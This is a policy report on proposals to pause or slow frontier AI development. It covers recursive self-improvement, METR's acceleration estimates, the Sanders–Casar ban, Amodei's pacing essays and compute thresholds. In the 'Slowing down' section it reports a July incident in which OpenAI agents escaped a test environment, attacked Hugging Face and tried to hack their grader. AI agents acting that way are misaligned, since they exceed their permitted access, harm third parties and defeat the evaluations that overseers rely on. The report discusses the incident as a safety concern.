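# Controlling the pace of frontier AI development: what a working mechanism needs, and how metaphors shape the debate

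## The missing brake pedal and the parts of a control mechanism

Proposals to control the pace of frontier AI development would slow or stop work on the most capable general-purpose AI models, and later let that work resume. On 4 June 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave these proposals an image that the press kept repeating. He told BBC *Newsnight* that the AI industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal", as quoted in The Journal's *Anthropic calls for global 'pause' of AI development*. Anthropic makes the Claude models and is one of the companies accelerating AI development.

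Clark wanted the ability to slow down, and did not ask anyone to stop at once. In a longer interview two weeks later, the BBC's *Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder* (2026), he said that Anthropic hoped to build the pedal so that the world would have an option. One way to use it, he suggested, would be to keep collecting the benefits in biology and medicine but pause AI research for long enough to absorb the social changes. Some coverage missed the distinction between having the option and using it. The Week's *Can we really put the brakes on AI development?* describes him as calling for a "global freeze", while Scientific American's interpretation, that companies should be ready to slow down, was closer. A person can want the option built and still oppose using it this year. People who favour some kind of brake also disagree about what it should be for.

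The remark accompanied Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a paper by Marina Favaro and Clark published the same day. They argue that Anthropic is handing a growing share of AI development to its own models, and that this trend, taken far enough, leads to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build more capable successors. In "full" RSI, no human takes part. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly overtake human intelligence. Anthropic is not alone in worrying about RSI. In December 2025, OpenAI described it as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

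Favaro and Clark say that full RSI has not arrived and may never arrive. They describe three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, which they think is unlikely. In the second, AI does most of the development work while humans still choose the directions and judge the results, and they think the evidence points to this one. In the third, full RSI arrives. The supply of processing power would then largely set the pace, and small faults in a model's behaviour could compound as each generation built the next, until people lost control of the process.

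They support a slowdown only if several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, stop under the same terms and each can verify that the others have stopped. Otherwise the least cautious developers would catch up, and everyone might end up less safe. They concede that a single company could pause tomorrow, but say this would mostly change who is in front. If a verification system existed, Anthropic "expects" that it would slow down or pause, provided that other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. This is weaker than a promise, and it requires nothing of the company until somebody builds the system.

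Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, pointed out that the warning came the week after Anthropic filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing, and that in February the company had dropped its central pledge never to train a model without a prior guarantee of adequate safety measures. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, defended the February change by arguing that stopping alone while competitors continued would help nobody. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused the company of using safety talk to slow its rivals, which Anthropic denies. Suspicion about Anthropic's motives is reasonable, but it does not affect the argument about coordination, which rests on the weakness of a pause by one company alone.

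### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model starts as a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the network an enormous body of text, cut into fragments called tokens. The network predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training software adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Pretraining uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

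Compute is the processing power that such work consumes. Its unit is the FLOP, a floating-point operation, which is one step of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb puts the total for pretraining at about six FLOP per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would therefore need

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

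Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, would finish a pretraining run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations in about 17 days. Rules about training runs usually concern this total, which is easy to confuse with a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Pretraining needs many chips in a few places, along with the electricity to run them, so an outside party has something physical to act on before the run begins. A government could withhold chips, cap the size of a run or require a permit for it.

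Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and a grader, often software, scores each attempt. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to favour whatever scored well. Developers can repeat this many times on the same pretrained model, so it is less obvious where one training run ends and another begins. An outsider who wanted to limit this stage would need the company's records or some way to monitor its machines.

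Testing comes next, though in practice it overlaps with the other stages. Developers measure what the model can do, including dangerous things such as finding ways to break into other people's computers, and check whether it behaves as they intended. Outside assessors can run their own tests at this stage, and a regulator could require acceptable results before the developer goes further.

A company's own staff may use a model for months before the public sees it. This stage gets the least outside attention but matters most for RSI, because it is where one model helps to build the next. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that were already speeding up work inside the company. Their training runs ended between July and October 2026. To intervene at this stage, an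 outsider needs access to the company's offices, or at least to its data. One such arrangement is an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access like an employee's. Another would be a rule on how much AI research a company may hand to a model.

Public release is the last stage and the easiest to see. In the week of Clark's interview, President Trump signed an executive order that, as The Journal described it, gives the US government 30 days to conduct a preliminary review of the most powerful models before their release. The government can also intervene after release. Later in June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Such an order can work while the company runs the model on computers it controls,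 but nobody can recall the copies once a developer has published the parameters for anyone to download.

A limit on release alone would not have applied to Models 2, 3 and 4. That may be acceptable if the worry is what the public might do with a model, but if the worry is recursive self-improvement (RSI), a release rule applies too late, after the model has already been used to improve AI.

### Why speed became the issue in 2026

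The argument started with figures from Anthropic. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure is self-reported and counts lines of code, which are weak evidence of who decided what to build. A later measure, described in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, is meant to capture that on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works with full autonomy. At AL4 the model "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction, under human oversight. By August 2026, Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the measured research and development work, up from less than 1% in February, but it had not reached AL5 in any area. These numbers are also self-reported, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk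 in using AI systems to evaluate work that AI produced.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, produced better evidence in November, after spending about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that since October 2025 the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a composite index of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's broader judgement that the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guessed that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this guess very uncertain.

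An estimate from outside the company is a real improvement, but this one still relies on Anthropic's data. Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. The index covers only well-specified tasks whose results are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the speed-up look larger. However, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration.

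Much larger numbers circulate and deserve less weight. Anthropic employees, in informal polls, put their own productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI; METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. Even if every employee were right, the company as a whole would not move 12 times faster. Favaro and Clark invoke Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, for the reason. If a share *p* of a job runs *s* times faster and the rest runs as before, the whole job runs

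1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Speed up four fifths of a project tenfold and the project finishes about 3.6 times sooner. Speed up those four fifths without limit and the gain still cannot exceed five, because the remaining fifth takes as long as ever. At Anthropic human review of code has already become one such bottleneck.

The best-known trend line, METR's "time horizon", is also disputed. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 in the original dataset of METR (2026), and Anthropic puts the more recent pace at roughly four months. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that can be scored automatically. He argues that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons, and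 that the gap between the extrapolations and OpenAI's internal results widened between June and October. He uses little or no Anthropic data, because the company had not released comparably detailed figures. His criticism weakens forecasts that extend the benchmark trend to real research more than it weakens the finding that one company's models are improving faster than before. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR add, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

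If the pace of AI development has doubled, a six-month inquiry now spans as much progress as a one-year inquiry did before. By the time a rule that depends on a committee's findings takes effect, it applies to models much more advanced than those the committee studied.

### Six parts of a control mechanism

From here on, "control mechanism" means any arrangement that can slow or stop frontier AI development and let it resume, whoever operates it. Favaro and Clark write that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, and they separately insist on verification. This report's six-part checklist adds the activity that the limit covers and the consequence of breaking it. The checklist is not an established standard.

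The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows all six parts of a control mechanism. In March 2019, regulators around the world took the aircraft out of service after two crashes that killed 346 people.

| Part | Question | The Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What activity does the limit cover? | Flights by the MAX 8 and MAX 9 |
| Trigger | What fact or decision brings it into force? | A second crash within five months, and data pointing to a shared cause |
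| Authority | Who orders it? | In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA); elsewhere, other regulators |
| Verification | How can anyone tell whether operators comply? | Radar and transponders reveal flights; inspectors have access to airlines |
| Enforcement | What happens to a violator? | Fines, or loss of the certificate an airline needs to operate |
| Release condition | What lifts the limit? | Corrected flight-control software, other repairs and new pilot training, to the regulator's satisfaction |

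The table simplifies what happened. China's regulator acted two days before the FAA, which at first saw no basis for a grounding, so the same crash did not trigger both authorities at once. The target was also narrow, since the order stopped flights but not production. Boeing kept building the aircraft until January 2020, by which time it had some 400 of them in storage. A rule against releasing AI models would similarly let developers keep building them, but an unreleased model, unlike a parked aircraft, could help design its successor. The FAA also had no release condition ready. It grounded the type pending further investigation, worked out the requirements during the grounding, and let the aircraft fly again after twenty months.

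Verification was the easiest part for aviation because an airliner in flight is hard to hide. But a training run, as Anthropic observes, is far easier to conceal than a missile silo, and its inputs have many harmless uses.

Anthropic's June 2026 offer covers little of the checklist. Its target is "frontier AI development", but it is unclear whether that includes the internal use of finished models. The offer names no authority and sets no release condition. The only enforcement it implies is that the other developers would start again if one cheated. Its trigger is that other developers have verifiably slowed down, so two companies making the same offer would each wait for the other until somebody gave them a common starting date.

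## Deciding what the mechanism is for

A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly everything, needs a limit that no developer may exceed and penalties severe enough to deter violations. If the purpose is to give safety researchers another year, a way to measure the pace of development is more useful than a limit. Much of the argument in 2026 was between people who wanted different things from a mechanism, including some who wanted none.

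### Stopping

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The ban would cover developing or deploying any AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The pause would cover advanced AI development more generally and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had issued safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans to the department before building an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*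 (2026). Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

The sponsors have already narrowed their definition of superintelligence once. Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". That might have covered a product already on the market. NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI as capable as a person. The later definition requires a system to exceed human performance in most domains. But the bill also bans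 systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", and Roll Call lists the capacity to deceive humans among these. Read literally, that provision would probably cover some current models.

Earlier calls to halt AI development allowed for it to resume. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No major laboratory paused, and no government imposed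 a moratorium. Four months after the letter, Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. Governments turned to testing instead, and that November Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes.

The same nonprofit published a shorter statement in October 2025. Its signatories, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. In March 2026, Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* also proposed a temporary measure, a halt to the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. The September ban on superintelligence has no condition that would end it. Strictly, only the pause in the new bill is a control mechanism, because only the pause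 lets development resume.

Bernie Sanders says that AI companies' leaders acknowledge they are losing control of their systems, and he argues that it is therefore irresponsible to let them build more capable ones. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to halt development if it outran their safeguards, but none had taken meaningful steps to back this up, according to his Senate office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, both endorsed Sanders's bill in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

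A better argument for stopping came from Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Common Dreams (2026) reports their view that regulating models case by case is bound to fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. A developer could pass every test, receive official approval and still be heading for disaster. If they are right, approaching the danger slowly is not much safer than approaching it fast, because nobody will know when to stop.

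However, a permanent ban also depends on measurement. Nobody can say for certain, before building a system, whether it will exceed people in most domains, and a ban that applies only once the system exists comes too late. In practice, the pause and the list of precursors would restrain developers more than the ban itself. But the pause ends once the department issues rules, however lax, so a president who wanted superintelligence built could appoint a secretary to write weak ones.

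Some scholars raise a broader objection, that even a tiny probability of extinction outweighs any finite benefit. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) reply that restricting research in democracies might not lower the probability, since authoritarian states would carry on. They add that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the stakes may be enormous on both sides. Their reply works well against a ban in one country but is weaker against a worldwide ban. The bill instructs the US government to seek a worldwide ban, but the government would still have to secure one.

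### Slowing down

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should keep building more capable models but do it more slowly. He says two things changed his mind over the summer. One was that AI had begun to advance much faster, mainly because it was getting better at helping to build its successors. The other was an incident in July, when more than 1,000 OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) got out of a test environment and, without being asked to, attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They also tried to hack the software that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

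In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world, and he compares studying their alignment (whether they pursue what their developers intend) to studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

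A year or two is a lot of slowing. If critical capabilities are *T* months away at the present pace and the aim is to gain *E* months, development has to run at

*T* / (*T* + *E*)

of its present speed. Take Amodei's 6 to 12 months for the dangerous swarm as a rough value of *T*, although he does not equate the two. One extra year then means going at between a third and a half of the present speed. Two extra years means between a fifth and a third. The steps he has announced so far are much smaller. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and he has suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor. It would take four to six of those waits to add up to a year. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, made a similar complaint in Common Dreams, where he said that nothing in the proposals would stop progress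 from accelerating dramatically.

The suggested wait comes from a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November. It describes five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. Amodei also calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes AI can be built safely.

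Only the first of these reasons disappears if every country stops together. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz therefore reasonably asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. Bernie Sanders's Senate office noted that in February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same, but he was talking about slowing down, not stopping. His other two reasons suggest that he would oppose even a universal halt, so readers who accept only the argument about rivals may not have his support for one.

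Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September that he agreed with Amodei about pacing, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Neither endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Altman and Brockman then published their own proposal through OpenAI on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They think it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but want to limit how smart it becomes relative to people. The limit could loosen as people became more capable and safety methods improved. They also want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, and suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as part of the yardstick.

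Amodei would limit how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman would limit how far it gets ahead of people. A speed limit alone would let AI get any distance ahead, given enough time. A limit on the gap could halt progress for years if people failed to catch up. Altman and Brockman argue for limiting the gap because people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding, even if it is perfectly aligned. Taken seriously, this argument comes close to justifying Sanders's ban, and they do write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control. But they give no figure for the permissible gap and leave that decision to "society".

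A slowdown is harder to check than a halt. During a halt, an inspector who finds a large training run in progress has found a violation. To catch a company developing at full speed when it had promised half, the inspector needs an agreed measure of progress and access to the work while it continues. This is why Amodei starts with embedded evaluators. He next wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits together, and he warns that some forms of agreement are legally difficult and need government support. Because laws take time, he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

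### Keeping the option open

The phrase "pacing the frontier" came from a July 2026 letter by employees of the American frontier companies. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. By 28 July the letter had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to GitHub user akrolsmir's copy of the list (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The total later passed 1,300.

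Like Clark, the signatories wanted the option to exist but did not ask anyone to use it yet. Sanders, arguing for an immediate pause, cited a July warning from "more than 1000 scientists at the top AI companies" (as quoted by NDTV), almost certainly this letter. The warning supports his view of the risk, but the signatories asked for much less than he did.

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, read the employees' letter as resting on three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to handle the risk. They are unsure about all this but still want the United States to act now, though only through "low-regret" policies, which would do little harm if the risks turned out to be overblown. They think good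 preparation might even let AI advance faster than it does today, because the government could manage the risks of automated research as they arose.

Winter and Bullock had developed the same idea in April under the name radical optionality. They assume that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years and that nobody knows what it will be able to do. They also assume that a technology with major military uses will need some government oversight, and that the necessary institutions take years to build. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate well later. That capacity consists of expert staff, flexible legal powers and access to information about what the companies are doing.

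Their case against regulating early draws on history. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer made most of the act obsolete almost at once. The American government's hands-off approach to the early internet has worked out better. Rules also tend to stay in place, so a government that commits itself too soon may find it hard to change course.

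The word "radical" refers to the spending. Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost unlimited money and effort on preparation, and they say that even a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost "a thousand times over". At those odds, the spending breaks even if success is worth 20 times the cost. For a $10 billion programme that is $200 billion, which is of the same order as the damage Amodei fears from a single botnet. Taken literally, a thousandfold return would require success to be worth 20,000 times the cost, or $200 trillion for the same programme. That is more than the world produces in a year, but their conclusion doesn't need a return that large.

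Someone has to decide to exercise an option. Winter and Bullock allow that a real regulatory response could become necessary if "dire risks to public safety" appear, but a government could argue for months about whether events had met that condition. Their account of how long institutions take to build is a good reason to start now, but it also means that if Amodei's 6 to 12 months is right, the capacity will arrive after it is needed.

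Bullock's more recent remarks suggest that he no longer thinks preparation is the only thing worth doing. In November he said that he agreed with many of the proposals in Amodei's second essay, which include limits as well as preparation, and challenged Anthropic to support a strong federal bill containing them. He criticized the company because, by his account, the only federal bill it had supported was an industry draft from October that would have restricted the government's ability to block dangerous models. His support for limits is compatible with radical optionality, which always allowed for regulation once the danger was clear, but it shows how quickly someone can move from preparing for regulation to supporting it.

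Designers with this aim should build verification and authority first. The government can leave the target and the trigger undecided for a while, but not indefinitely, because companies and foreign governments will want to know in advance what would bring a limit into force.

### No brake

President Trump rejected a slowdown in a speech at the United Nations on 22 September. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes him as saying of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." He expects it to be bigger than the industrial revolution and believes that whoever wins the race to it "wins". He has been less absolute in practice, since he had already signed the June order on government review of powerful models before their release.

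The rhetoric contains a serious point about the harm delay can do, and Amodei makes it more vividly than Trump does. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, some people will die because AI was slowed. Winter and Bullock cite nuclear energy as a precedent. They argue that regulation made nuclear plants too expensive to compete, and that air pollution from other fuels has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people.

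Some rough arithmetic shows how much this argument can carry. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of these deaths, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that a year's slowdown puts this off by a full year. The slowdown then costs 6 million lives. Suppose also that it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive. In expectation it saves more lives than it costs if it lowers that chance by more than

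6 million / 8 billion = 0.075%,

which is less than a tenth of a percentage point. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the break-even figure rises to 0.375%.

These numbers are small, so the harm from delay is not enough by itself to rule out a slowdown. An opponent also has to show that a year's delay would add almost no safety, or that it would make things worse by letting a less careful rival take the lead. The calculation probably overstates the harm as well, because a limit on new frontier models would leave doctors and biologists free to use the existing ones. But it ignores every benefit except longer life, and many people think the chance of such a catastrophe is already close to zero.

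In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades and under human control. They argue that the development of AI methods, the building of applications and their adoption by ordinary organisations proceed at different speeds. A much better model does not quickly transform the economy, because people have to find uses for it, test it and reorganise their work around it. They also consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

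Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, drastic limits designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would do harm. Restricting AI to a few approved developers would concentrate power in them, and a society that relies on keeping dangerous AI out of circulation would be poorly prepared if it spread anyway. They prefer to build resilience, which is society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source. For instance, if AI makes it easier to find flaws in software, defenders should use it to find and repair those flaws first. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to prioritise reducing uncertainty about AI. Winter and Bullock take a similar view, and a programme of inspectors, incident reports and better measurement could satisfy both pairs, though they would disagree about a legal power to halt development.

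Trump and the normal-technology camp both oppose a brake, but for nearly opposite reasons. Trump thinks superintelligence is real and will decide which country dominates, while Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI will be so powerful. Winter and Bullock reply to laissez-faire that if AI is that powerful, it resembles nuclear weapons more than nuclear power stations, and nobody thinks private individuals should be free to build nuclear weapons. This objection applies directly to Trump's position but not to Narayanan and Kapoor's.

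Their paper came out before this year's acceleration, and the new evidence weakens only part of it. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast concerns methods, and Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed that methods would improve slowly. The evidence does more damage to their argument about slow adoption. That argument holds for hospitals and banks, but recursive self-improvement requires only a handful of AI companies to adopt AI, and they have done so very fast. The July attack is also a problem for their argument, since it started inside a developer's own test and didn't depend on slow-moving customers adopting the agents. It was also the sort of limited, recoverable accident that resilience is supposed to handle.

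### The facts in dispute

Some of these differences are about values, such as how many present lives to risk to avoid a small chance of everyone dying. But much of the disagreement is about facts, and better evidence could change minds.

The most important question may be whether anyone can tell how dangerous a model is before it does harm. Amodei, Altman and Brockman all assume that developers can use tests to decide when to proceed. Westover and Sheffield deny this, and Altman and Brockman concede that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. If the tests don't work, there is no reliable way to decide when to end a slowdown, and the case for stopping gets much stronger. Evaluators could help answer this question by predicting a new model's dangerous abilities before each test and publishing how often they were right.

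People also disagree about what a year of delay would achieve. Amodei's case depends on researchers making progress on safety at a useful rate during that time. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small trial of this, and the company could report which faults its staff found and fixed during the delay but would otherwise have missed. If there were very few, the downsides of delay would matter more.

Views also differ on how much warning people will get. Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades of gradual change, long enough for ordinary institutions to adapt. Radical optionality needs a few years, and Amodei talks about months. If a government plans for decades but has only months, it will have no working agency when it needs one. If change comes much more slowly than it planned for, it will have spent money on inspectors with little to inspect. This second mistake does less harm than the first if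 the government has only prepared, but it does much more harm if the government has also banned things.

Whether foreign rivals would use a slowdown to get ahead is also a factual question, and Amodei, Trump and the bill's sponsors answer it differently. But even a perfect agreement with every rival would not settle whether careful people can build superintelligence safely, on which Amodei and Sanders disagree. Amodei thinks they can, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz found no explanation in the second essay of how the company would learn that it was wrong.

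## Limits set by computing power

A regulator can cap the computing power used to train a model without first working out how dangerous the model will be. This appeals to people who doubt safety tests. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a global "pause button" for large training runs. They chose compute as the trigger because tests only look for dangers that somebody has already thought of. They accept that compute measures risk only indirectly, but a developer can estimate how much compute a run will use before it begins, so a government can act before the model exists.

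### Why compute is the usual target

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out the standard case for governing AI through compute. Compute is easier to detect, withhold and measure than the data, algorithms and talent that also go into a model, and a few companies control its supply.

Large AI computing clusters are easy to detect because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 130 megawatts, roughly the consumption of 100,000 American homes. A data centre this size can cover several football fields, and its owner needs permits and a grid connection. A determined owner might still hide one underground, and satellite images don't show what the chips are computing. Finding that out requires inspections or meters on the chips.

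Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas once an algorithm is published, anyone can keep using it. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Officials can also count chips and look up their speed, but they have no comparable way to measure a research team's talent.

A single company dominates some stages of the AI chip supply chain. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, when *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* came out. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. Outside China, most AI developers rent their chips from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Google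 and Amazon also design their own chips but rely on TSMC to make them. The US government already uses these bottlenecks to keep advanced chips from China.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that the concentration could fade in about the time it would take to develop tamper-resistant meters and install them in enough chips.

### What a training run adds up to

As a formula, the rule of thumb for pretraining compute is

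*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

for a model with *P* parameters and *D* training tokens. Running a token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The formula applies to "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count toward the total. If a tenth of the 400 billion were active, the total would be 3.6 × 10²⁴.

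In guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) lets developers use this formula or calculate from the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*.

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* the length of the run in seconds, *H* each chip's peak speed and *U* the share of that speed the chips achieve on average. Take 100,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the speed of an H100, at 40% utilisation. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so they reach 10²⁶ FLOP in

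10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. The same cluster would train the dense 400-billion-parameter model in ten and a half days.

### The thresholds in law and in proposals

The AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This threshold was still in force on 27 July 2026, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The example model's training compute is more than three times this threshold.

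A developer whose model crosses the threshold doesn't have to stop. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, and then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer may argue that its model is not among the most capable. The Commission can impose the same duties on the developer of a model below the threshold if that model is just as capable. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a model's recall from the market.

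The United States set its threshold ten times higher. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and to share their safety test results. No publicly known model had reached that level at the time. The threshold was 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP to define the models they cover. Both are mainly transparency laws, and neither covers the example model.

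Compute limits that prohibit training exist only in proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or for ways to verify them. Four would make training illegal above a specified compute level, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP depending on the proposal.

| Rule or proposal | Training compute | What applies above the line | Time for the example cluster to reach it |
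|---|---|---|---|
| Scher's proposal | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | 7 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban | 2.9 days |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification and safety duties | 2.9 days |
| 2023 executive order (revoked) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Reporting to the government | 29 days |
| California and New York laws | 10²⁶ FLOP | Mainly transparency duties | 29 days |
| Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals | 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban | 9.5 months |

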